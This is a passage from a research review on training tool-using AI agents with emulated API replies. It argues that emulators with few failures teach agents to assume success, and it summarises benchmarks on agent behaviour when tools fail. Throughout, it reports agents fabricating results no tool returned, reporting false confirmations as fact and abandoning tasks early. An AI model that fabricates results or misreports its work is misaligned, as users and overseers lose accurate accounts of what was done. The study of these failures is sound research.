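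Recorded calls fixed most of these problems, but only for errors that the call itself caused. Wang and colleagues kept a provoked failure only if a second language model confirmed that it had returned a proper error message about the fault in the call. This check would normally have discarded unrelated server failures, so the improved simulator had little chance to learn about outages.

### Training an emulator on real replies

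MirrorAPI, the trained emulator in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, is based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. Its training set has 95,272 pairs of requests and replies. Most were collected by sending requests to live services, and GPT-4o wrote some in imitation of real pairs. The developers removed most failed calls, using the same keywords as StableToolBench to find them, but kept around 10,000 that failed because of a missing or incorrect argument.

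They tested the model on 200 successful calls and 100 failed ones, all to services that were not in its training data. GPT-4o rated each emulated reply from 1 to 10 for how well it fit the documentation and the request.

| Emulator | Successful calls | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning about the service first | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 2.99 | 1.71 |
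| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 8.28 |
| MirrorAPI, reasoning first | 6.51 | 8.64 |

All the prompted models in the table did worse on failed calls than on successful ones. The gap was widest for o1-preview, which was otherwise the best of them but no better at imitating failures. When GPT-4o reasoned about how the service worked before answering, it did better on failed calls but worse on successful ones. Training had a far larger effect, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on failed calls from 1.71 to 8.28.

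MirrorAPI's replies to failed calls were also closer to the real replies than GPT-4o's were, scoring 94.1 against 36.0 on a measure of similarity in meaning that runs up to 100. Neither this measure nor the previous one shows how often an emulator returned a success for a failed call, because a badly worded error also lowers the score. Error messages are usually short and repetitive, which may make them easier to learn than a long list of search results. Still, the results are good evidence that training on real failures teaches an emulator to return errors, even for unfamiliar services.

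MirrorAPI learned from a record of real services in which outages were rare. During collection, the developers tried each failing request up to three times, which would have replaced many transient failures, such as timeouts, with successes. The keyword filter then removed calls that had failed because a service was temporarily unavailable.

#### What happens when the examples are all successes

Liu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of training data by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters to act as an emulator, using different mixtures of examples. They trained one version only on successful calls that changed the stored data, then tested it on the 100 calls in *EnvSimBench* that change nothing, of which 20 fail and 80 succeed.

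This version answered none of those 100 calls correctly. It wrote the kind of success message that normally follows an update, even when the right reply was an error. It still left the data unchanged in 96% of cases, so it had learned to recognise when nothing should change but not to report this to the agent. Before any fine-tuning, the base model had matched 18% of the replies.

Another version was trained on 6,230 examples, including 1,000 failures and 1,000 successful calls that changed nothing. It matched 78% of the replies to the same 100 calls, about as many as the large general-purpose models did. Only exact matches counted, so some of the first version's misses may be differences in format. Even so, an emulator trained without failures can evidently lose the ability to write them, and a fairly modest number of examples can prevent that.

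### An emulator that returns too many errors

In Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, the emulator errs on the side of failure by design. They had a language model explore 993 real tools on 240 servers and stored every call with its reply. They then wrote practice tasks whose answers appear in those stored replies. During training, the emulator handles each of the agent's calls by comparing it with the store:

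1. If the arguments are identical to those of a stored call, it returns the stored reply.
2. If the call means the same as a stored one, for instance because only a plural differs, a language model selects the stored reply.
3. If the call differs in a minor detail, such as the file format requested, the language model writes a new reply based on the stored ones.
4. If the call differs in substance from everything in the store, the agent receives an error.

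The last rule applied to 34.7% of 124,765 calls in 16 evaluations, two and a half times the error rate in the Agent-Reflex log. The two figures come from different tools and agents, and some of the rejected calls would also have failed on the live servers. But the emulator rejects calls unlike those in its store, even when they are valid. If a traveller's agent searches for hotels near Lisbon's airport and the store contains only a search for the city centre, the agent gets an error from a search that would have worked.

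Lu and colleagues accept this because they built each task from a known sequence of calls, so an agent seldom needs to depart far from it to find the answer. Their figures are consistent with this argument, since 75.8% of the agent's calls in successful attempts exactly matched the known sequence, while 66.8% of the calls in failed attempts differed substantially from the stored ones. But the same figures would appear if some agents had chosen a sensible alternative route and failed only because the emulator blocked it.

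The rule does keep invented data away from the agent. Of the replies that were not errors, 78.9% were exact copies of real output. Training in this environment evidently worked reasonably well despite the many unwarranted errors. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 28.1% to 41.5% on Firefly's own test tasks and improved its scores on three public benchmarks.

Firefly's errors are still a poor substitute for the ones that other emulators leave out. The developers excluded every server that requires a login, which removes most cases where permission could be denied. Repeating an unfamiliar call will also normally bring the same rejection, whereas a real timeout may clear on the next attempt.

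## Why training without failures teaches an agent to assume success

If an emulator rarely returns failures, an agent that ignores possible failures can earn as much reward as a careful one, or slightly more, so reinforcement learning does not favour the careful agent. Arithmetic with the hotel booking example shows how strong this effect could be, and tests of trained agents support part of the argument.

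### Checking a confirmation does not pay

Suppose an agent has just received a confirmation from `create_booking`. It can tell the traveller straight away or look up the booking first. Let *p* be the chance that the confirmation is a silent failure, such as a booking for the wrong nights. A completed task earns a reward of 1 and a check costs *c* = 0.05. If the booking is wrong, a check leads to recovery with probability *r* = 0.8. The average rewards are then:

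no check = 1 − p

check = 1 − p + pr − c

Checking pays only if *p* exceeds c/r, which is 0.0625 here.

| Chance of a silent failure | Reward without a check | Reward with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.948 |
| 6.25% | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

If 1% of confirmations are wrong in training, an agent does best by skipping the check, but skipping it is the worse policy if 10% are wrong in use. These numbers are illustrative. The same reversal happens whenever the failure rate is below c/r in training and above it in use.

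In an emulator without stored bookings, *p* is zero because no record can contradict the confirmation. Benchmarks can have the same effect. Mansoor and colleagues point out that ToolBench and AgentBench treat a tool's reply as an accurate account of what happened, so checking has no benefit there. Emulators may also lower *r*, because the same language model may answer the lookup and repeat its earlier confirmation. With *r* at 0.2, checking would be worthwhile only above a failure rate of 25%.

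GRPO can discourage checking more strongly than these averages suggest, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Say that four of eight rollouts check the booking, four don't, and all eight succeed. The rollouts that check get a reward of 0.95 and the others get 1. The standard deviation is 0.025, so every check gets an advantage of −1 and every skipped check +1. The advantages would be just as large if four rollouts had succeeded and four had failed. At *p* = 0.10, about two-thirds of groups with this split contain no silent failure among the four rollouts that skip the check. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the group, training still discourages checking at this rate, and it starts to favor checking only when *p* is a little over 25%. This applies if each check lowers the reward by a fixed amount, for instance as a penalty for a redundant call. If a check instead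 adds a small risk of failing the task, the plain averages are a better guide.

Reinforcement learning can also encourage checking, though. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 attempts by a fine-tuned agent with 100 by the same agent after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the agent was better at checking what it had written by reading it back, and at solving a task after a failed command. Recovery from errors was still its weakest skill.

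### Recovery is seldom sampled

A group of eight rollouts with five tool calls each contains 40 calls. If each call fails independently with probability *q*, the chance that a group has no failures is (1 − *q*)^40. That is about 67% at a failure rate of 1%, 0.3% at 13.8% (the rate in Dong and colleagues' log of real tool replies), and 0.01% at 20%.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, ran into this problem when testing small models on a repeated tool call at eight failure rates. The three lowest rates, 0.1% and below, produced no failures, so Mao had to run a second experiment that forced failures to occur.

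A failure is most useful for training if at least one rollout recovers from it. According to *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Qwen3-8B recovers in only around 20% of the cases where it makes an error on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. If the same share of rollouts recovered from any failure, about 8% of groups would contain a recovery at a 1% failure rate, and just under 70% at a 20% rate. Without a recovery in the group, GRPO can discourage what the agent wrote after the error but has no better response to reinforce. Fission-GRPO addresses this by starting a new group of rollouts from each failed call, which raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO.

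*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortage of recoveries outside tool use. The researchers trained models to reach the right answer from a partial solution in which another copy of the model had planted a mistake. At first the models almost never recovered, so in many groups of attempts every attempt earned the same reward and the models learned nothing from them. The researchers then also trained the models to imitate short repairs that the models themselves had written when the mistake was pointed out.

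Too high a failure rate can also hurt training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen tool calls returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The clean accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model held steady at failure rates up to 5% but fell clearly at 10%, because too few rollouts succeeded and earned a reward.

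#### Does an unpractised skill shrink?

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study what happens to correct behaviour that is too rare to appear in a group. They derive the chance that a group changes the model without containing a single example of it:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

*N* is the number of rollouts, *μ* is the chance that a rollout succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that it succeeds through the rare behaviour. The first term covers all groups without the rare behaviour. The other two terms subtract the groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, since equal rewards give no training signal. With eight rollouts, a success rate of 50% and recoveries in 1% of rollouts, the result is about 92%.

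Training on such a group shifts probability towards the successes in it. Plyusov and colleagues show that correct behaviour missing from the group can then become less likely, even as the total probability of success rises. Their evidence comes from a simulation, a maze, and language models trained mainly on mathematics.

The result applies more directly to checking than to recovery. Plyusov and colleagues analyse alternative answers to the same prompt, and checking a booking is an alternative to reporting it without a check. The agent makes that choice after every confirmation, so each group of successful bookings can affect it. Retrying after a timeout is an alternative only to other responses to a timeout. Rollouts without timeouts affect it indirectly, through the weights that the model uses in both situations. The theory therefore predicts that an agent will lose the habit of checking,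 but it firmly supports only the prediction that recovery will improve little.

### Invalid calls can earn full reward

Suppose a valid booking call earns a reward *V*, and an invalid one, which the real tool would reject, earns a lower reward *L*. If an emulator accepts every call and the score depends on its replies, both calls earn *V*, and GRPO does not favor the valid one. If the emulator rejects a share *d* of invalid calls, their average reward is (1 − d)V + dL, which is d(V − L) less than the reward for valid calls. A rejection rate of 70%, close to that of Gecko's helper model for errors of meaning, preserves 70% of the true gap of V − L.

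Rejecting 70% of invalid calls is often enough to teach an agent to avoid them. If an accepted call earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the agent does better with a valid call unless the extra work of getting it right, such as looking up a room type first, carries a penalty of more than 0.7. But this assumes that the emulator misses invalid calls at random. Checks like those of Yue and colleagues and *SynthTools* may catch nearly every missing argument, while an emulator without booking records still accepts every request for a room that is already taken. The average rejection rate could still be high, yet the agent would have no incentive to avoid requesting taken rooms.

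If the emulator also rejects a share *f* of valid calls, the gap shrinks further, and the factor becomes *d* − *f*. In the MCP-Persona comparison, the simulator built only from documentation rejected 68% of invalid calls and 52% of valid calls, which would leave 16% of the true gap.

A separate check of the result largely solves this problem. *Fission-GRPO*, for example, compares the agent's tool calls with a known correct set, so a wrong argument lowers the reward regardless of the tool's reply. A program can also compare the final state of a database with the state the task requires. That second check works only if reliable code updates the database. If the emulator updates it, a booking for a non-existent room may also be recorded there.

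A final check doesn't supply the missing failures, however. An agent that received a false confirmation can learn to avoid the bad call next time, but it never saw an error message, so it couldn't practise responding to one. The check also lowers the reward after a silent failure, but at a 1% failure rate, looking up the booking still isn't worth 0.05 in reward.

### How agents trained without failures respond to errors

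*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of these predictions. It gave models 199 tasks and replaced the reply to the first tool call with one of six errors: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, an unreadable reply or a reply in the wrong format. A model got credit if it then made the correct call again.

Three of the models were trained with ToolRL, a public recipe that uses GRPO on examples without such errors. The table compares each one with its counterpart without this training. The last column averages the six errors.

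| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy after an error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.3% → 33.2% |

Accuracy on clean tasks rose in all three cases, while accuracy after an error fell slightly. Given the size of the test, each decline is too small to be convincing on its own. But none of the improvement on clean tasks carried over to tasks with an error, which is what the sampling argument predicts.

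Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage. Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on clean examples scored 59.8% on clean tasks but only 2.1% after an error.

Larger models trained with other reinforcement learning methods don't show a consistent decline. Models trained with MUA-RL, which trains agents in conversations with simulated users, did better after errors than the corresponding Qwen3 models at 8 and 32 billion parameters, but worse at 14 billion.

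The test measures persistence more than belief in success. The ToolRL version of Qwen2.5-3B made no further call in 47% of its failures after an error. In those cases it often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and the user should try again later, so it had detected the problem. Reporting the problem may even be the right response to a refused login, but the test gave no credit for it. ToolRL also trains on fixed examples rather than emulated replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of success bias in an emulator. Zhou and colleagues did find that training on other disturbances, such as misleading tool descriptions, recovered some of the lost accuracy.

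### Reasons the effect may be smaller

Language models are pretrained on many error messages, so an agent may still recognise one even if its emulator never writes any. But recognising an error doesn't guarantee a good response. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models on calls that failed because of a mistake such as a missing argument. Given a choice of four calls, the models gave the faulty one an average probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the failure appeared in the conversation. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a success message or a neutral acknowledgement, and found that 83% of the effect came from the failed call's presence in the conversation. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones copied the failed call less.

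The same method could settle the objection for a larger agent. A researcher would show the agent the same call, once with an error and once with a success message, both before and after training on an emulator. If its two responses differ as much after training as before, the agent has kept the knowledge.

**A short reinforcement learning run may not erase the assumption of success.** Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks, including tool-use examples from ToolAlpaca. Reinforcement learning left the model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to a similar level on the new task lowered them. They attribute this to reinforcement learning training the model on its own outputs, which keeps it closer to the original. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting after supervised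 fine-tuning.

*AgentRobustBench* shows a similar pattern, with a small loss after reinforcement learning and a near-total loss after fine-tuning. But the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover general knowledge, instructions and coding. They don't test responses to failed tools, and those responses are much closer to what the training changes. To test the objection, a developer could save copies of an agent throughout a long training run without failures and test each copy with injected errors. A flat score would support the objection, and a steady decline would count against it.

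**The agent may be able to tell emulated replies from real ones.** It could then learn to trust the emulator's confirmations while staying careful with a real service's. Human judges struggled to tell StableToolBench's replies from real ones, but a model might detect patterns that people miss, such as reply length. This would limit the harm, though it might also keep useful habits from carrying over to real tools. Researchers could test this by giving a trained agent the same confirmation in the emulator's wording and in the real service's, then counting how often it looks up the booking. The objection holds if the agent looks up the booking more often after the real service's wording and showed no such difference before training.

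## How agents behave when tools fail

Agents usually notice an error message, but they often accept a wrong reply that looks normal. Several research groups have found this by injecting failures into working tools and recording what agents do next. The agents' behaviour falls into five types, each more common after some failures than others.

| Behaviour | In the hotel example | Failures that tend to bring it out |
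|---|---|---|
| Pointless retry | Keeps sending the same booking for a hotel that doesn't exist | Persistent errors, mainly in very small models |
| Early surrender | Reports that the booking failed after one network error | Transient errors |
| Fabricated success | Reports a booking number that no tool returned | Calls that never ran, refused access |
| Unnoticed bad data | Picks the cheapest hotel from a list that lost half its entries | Incomplete, altered or falsely successful replies |
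| Proper recovery | Looks the booking up after a timeout, then tries again | Visible errors, when a retry or another tool works |

### Nine faults on real software

The test suite from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* covers the widest range of failures. Its 30 tasks use real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task has a known answer and a second way to reach it. The researchers tested four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2,100 runs with one fault each. A separate model compared every final answer with the known one. A run counts as an "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or the run ended without a result.

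| Fault | Correct | Wrong, stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Not found | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Network error | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Script error | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Locked database | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| Partial result | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

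The researchers call every wrong answer stated as fact a fabrication, so the column combines two behaviours. The first is failing to notice missing data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The second is making up a figure, as an agent does when it states one after a tool has refused it access.

The models also differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 5.5%, while the figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 19% and 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as accurate as DeepSeek-V4, at 63%, but stated wrong answers as fact more than three times as often. The researchers conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but in their breakdown the fault type explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variation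 comes from something else, such as the task or chance. They also don't report how the agents did on the same tasks without a fault, and some of the errors, especially by the smallest model, may have nothing to do with the injected failures.

### Retrying too much and giving up too soon

Pointless retries are a problem for very small models. Gumaan found that a failed call in the conversation makes a model more likely to make the same call again, and also let a model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 office tasks. The model solved 42% of the tasks, and 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failed call. Instructing it not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference to how often it did so.

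Deleting the failed call from the conversation raised the repeat rate to 80%. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same conversation led to the same call. Blocking the exact text of earlier failed calls cut repeats to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks than before.

Larger models seldom repeat calls so exactly. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Each trial contained at most one of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value. Depending on the fault, agents then called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but they used identical arguments each time in fewer than 2%.

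In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents repeated a visibly failing call three or more times in 129 of 1,535 runs with a persistent fault. Of those 129 runs, 7% ended in a false answer, compared with 21% of the runs with at most one retry. Part of the difference may arise because agents retried more when they were refused access, and those runs usually ended in an honest failure anyway. Still, there is little sign that repeated failures lead agents to invent answers.

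Some agents give up when they should try again. In one *ComplexMCP* task (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 had to like a friend's latest post in a simulated messaging app. It found the post but stopped after receiving a network issue message that included an instruction to try again. It truthfully told the user that it couldn't complete the action. The reference solution calls a tool that speeds up the app's network and succeeds on the second attempt.

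ComplexMCP has 47 tasks, more than 300 tools and random failures. GPT-5.1 completed 19% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 55%, and human volunteers 94%. GPT-5.1 made only 2.6 valid calls per task on average, while Gemini 3 Flash and the volunteers each made about ten. That fits Li and colleagues' explanation that GPT-5.1 often gives up. But they report no scores with the failures switched off, so it is unclear how much the failures lowered scores. Other weaknesses lowered them too. For example, agents often assumed that a shopping cart was empty and paid for items left over from an earlier session.

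Agents also seemed to give up early in the nine-fault test. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, 25% to 39% of runs ended with the agent admitting failure, even though each retry had a 50% chance of success and every task had another solution. For a traveller, this is annoying but much less harmful than an agent reporting a booking that doesn't exist.

### Results that no tool returned

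An agent can fabricate a result without any tool failing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

The program around the agent was largely responsible. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without running the call. In 462 of the 469 runs where commercial models ran no tool, they had written both together. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this program but in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface.

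Simulated tools don't seem to cause the fabrication. Gurram ran 80 other tasks with four OpenAI models, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as web search. The agents fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Refused access can also lead to fabrication, though agents usually report the refusal. In the nine-fault test, 15% of runs with a permission denial and 13% of those with a login error ended in a false answer. A short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered these rates to 6% and 7%. The same instruction did not lower the rate for partial results, which went from 38% to 40%, because an agent can follow the instruction only if it notices that something is missing.

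### Bad data that looks normal

Kraishan's experiment separates noticing a fault from recovering from it. A language model that was not told whether there was a fault read each tool reply and what the agent wrote next, then judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 trials because some faults never took effect.

| Condition | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Same final state as a run without faults |
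|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three visible errors equally often, even though the errors require different responses. They caught about 59% of the corrupted values, but that rate is less impressive given that they also reported problems in 27% of the no-fault trials, where the call had succeeded.

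The last column makes corruption look almost harmless, because it compares only the data stored in the environment. If an agent reads a wrong hotel price and passes it on to the traveller, the hotel's database is still correct.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10 points more often, and recovered no more often. The judge saw only what an agent wrote to the user or in its next message, so a model that noticed a fault and worked around it without saying so would count as missing it. That could explain at least part of this odd result.

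In the nine-fault test, agents gave fewer false answers when they reasoned before acting. When they acted without reasoning first, false answers rose from 17% to 26% of all runs, and from 38% to 52% after a partial result. The share of correct answers didn't change.

#### Changing only the reply

An experiment in the nine-fault paper tested whether the content of a reply causes the false answers. For each of 27 tasks, it kept the task and the moment of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. A misleading partial result led to a false answer in 35% of runs, compared with 20% for an empty result and 16% for an explicit denial. This is good evidence that plausible data does more harm than no data. It also suggests that an emulator that adds only error messages would leave out the failures that agents handle worst.

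#### Newer models, with and without a warning

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in more capable models. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and replaces a chosen tool's reply with an error or a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. Each failure is transient or persistent. They tested every model with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures. The table gives the share of tasks completed. Stopping properly when no other solution exists counts as completion.

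| Model | No failure | Error, transient | Error, persistent | Bad data, transient | Bad data, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
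| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 55.5% | 44.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |

Without a warning, bad data reduced all three models' scores to below 10%. The warning helped Claude and Gemini a lot, so they can evidently detect many of these faults but don't normally check for them. With the warning, Claude's score recovered almost completely from transient errors, which a single retry would have cleared. GPT-5.5's average score across the four kinds of failure also rose, from 31% to 44%.

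In Kraishan's study, a similar instruction to check whether each result was as expected had no effect on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies differ in the models, the wording of the instruction and how obvious the errors were, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

#### Other tests of altered replies

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to introduce failed calls, missing data, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant text into tool replies. GPT-5.2's score on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench fell from 81 to 61. Qwen3-Max with reasoning fell from 87 to 56, and every other model they tested on these tasks also scored lower. Unclear or contradictory user requests had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5.2's score to 72.

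These drops are probably larger than ordinary faults would cause, because Wang and colleagues tuned the disturbances to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The scores combine all five disturbances, so they don't show how much of each drop was due to bad data.

Two other benchmarks support the general pattern. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found across 15,456 test cases that altered tool replies did more harm than altered tool descriptions, user requests or running conditions. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which introduces the benchmark ToolBench-X, attributes agents' failures on solvable tasks mainly to missing the anomaly or recovering badly, rather than to making too few tool calls or using too little computation.

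However, more suspicion isn't always better. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 short tasks. In 750 of them, the tool's reply contradicted what a model might plausibly remember, such as a company's share price, and the right response was to use the reply. With two models excluded because they called tools almost indiscriminately, the median model ignored the reply in 12% of finance tasks but in under 1% of cybersecurity tasks. An agent trained to distrust every surprising reply would probably do worse on this test.

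### When agents recover

Agents recover best from a visible error that a retry or a substitute tool can fix. In Kraishan's trials, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the share of runs reaching the usual final state. The small drops after the other three faults were within the normal variation between two runs of the same model. For example, the recovery rate after a timeout was 60%, compared with a baseline of 63.3%, which is too small a difference to suggest a serious weakness.

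In ToolMaze, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 70% of tasks without an error, 68% after a transient error and only 35% after a persistent one. Persistent errors are harder because the agent has to find another tool or recognise that none exists. Zhu and colleagues report that fault handling improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion, so larger models alone may not close the gap soon.

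### Whether the agent could have known

An agent that repeats false information may have ignored contrary evidence or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to tell these cases apart. It includes 1,191 runs with a fault, in which two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 performed airline and retail tasks.

In one of their four faults, the tool confirms a change to a flight reservation without making it. An agent can discover this by looking up the reservation. The table covers the 141 runs in their main analysis of this fault. Its totals are calculated from the figures for each model.

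| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the confirmation | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72%. They disregarded contrary evidence less often, in 30% of the 57 runs where they saw it (first row). In the other 84 runs, they did not look in time, although He and colleagues had made sure that a lookup was possible in every run. Choosing whether to look is like choosing whether to check a hotel booking before reporting it to the traveller.

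The models differed widely in whether they saw that the reservation was unchanged before telling the user about it. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw it only after telling the user that the change had gone through, and DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it. Checking also depended heavily on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which an agent saw the unchanged reservation in time fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and agents relied on the false confirmation in all 115.

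Agents can also miss an error when a single reply contains the evidence for it. Another fault moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight, and the same reply gave both dates. Agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

SSCBench also gives reason to read the other tests more carefully. Kraishan's corrupted numbers were 20% to 60% off. If a room costs €120 and the tool returns €150, an agent with no other source for the price can't tell that it's wrong. Some of the 41% of corrupted values that agents missed may have been undetectable, and the study doesn't include a count. He and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many agents had the evidence in time and count avoiding an error separately from correcting it later. Results on the two can differ sharply. Of the 27 agents that saw the reservation late, 26 eventually stopped endorsing the false confirmation,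 but 14 of the 17 that had relied on it despite seeing the evidence first still endorsed it at the end.

A fault test can also make a bad agent look robust. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52% to 75%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate hardly changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%, but only because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and was nearly always wrong even without the change.

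The scoring method matters just as much. When a panel of three language models judged the same pairs, the measured rise was only 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. The judges compared each answer with a reference text that described the task but didn't contain the correct values, so they often couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### What these tests say about emulators

These results can't show that training on emulated replies caused any of the behaviour. Most of the tested models come from developers who haven't disclosed what tools they used in training, or whether those tools ever failed. Tracing a weakness to an emulator requires testing the same model before and after training on the emulator's replies. AgentRobustBench makes such a comparison, but for training on fixed examples.

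Some of the behaviour also has a more immediate explanation. Gumaan's small models copied text that was already in the conversation, many of Gurram's fabricated results came from a program that never ran the call, and the agents in SSCBench no longer checked in time when a cue disappeared. A developer who found these problems in an agent trained on an emulator could easily blame the emulator for all of them.

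## Ways of putting failures into emulated responses

Developers can put failures into an emulator's replies in three ways. They can tell the emulator in its prompt to fail some of the time, use code to pick at random which calls fail and have the emulator write the error messages, or return a fixed error without calling the emulator. Language models are poor at following a stated probability, so code should normally decide when a call fails. The code also has to decide whether the failed call took effect, because getting this wrong can teach an agent to repeat a booking that already went through.

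| Method | What decides that a call fails | Source of the error text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted failure | The emulator | The emulator | Developers can't control the failure rate |
| Drawn failure | Code | The emulator | The message may reveal more than a real service would |
| Fixed error | Code | A stored string | Every failure of one type reads the same |

### Telling the emulator to fail

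Ruan and colleagues (2023) built ToolEmu, an early emulator of this kind, to test agents for dangerous behaviour, not to train them. It has two emulators, one for ordinary replies and one told to set up adverse conditions. *SafeAgent* (2025) has a similar pair. In its example, the agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, and the adversarial simulator fills the file with private content, such as confidential data. The call succeeds, which shows that adverse conditions need not include a failed call.

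To get timeouts and outages from a prompt, a developer would have to write something like "return an error for 14% of calls", which is close to the error rate in Dong and colleagues' log of real replies. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested this kind of instruction by asking eight models to answer 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise. At a requested rate of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 in only 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models nearly always chose whichever answer the prompt made even slightly more likely. Setting Gemini's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to the maximum changed almost nothing. An emulator that behaved this way would return hardly any errors at a requested 14% and would fail nearly every call at 60%.

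Other experiments found smaller but still large misses. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B missed the requested probability by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of outputting 1, and by 12 points when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and reasoning before answering didn't reliably help.

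Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 separate samples from each of 15 distributions, and 10 of the models failed on all 15. Their test is strict enough that a model would fail if it produced an outcome 74% of the time instead of 70%, but an emulator with that four-point error would still be usable. The errors that Yang and Zhang measured are far too large for a usable emulator.

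An emulator also sees its own earlier replies, which can make its failures too regular. Yang and Zhang asked models for ten answers in one response, each with a 15% chance of being 1. Most of the models usually produced exactly one 1, which should happen only about 35% of the time by chance. Qwen 3 produced no 1s in 98.8% of its responses. An agent trained on such regular failures could learn to expect no more errors in a task after the first.

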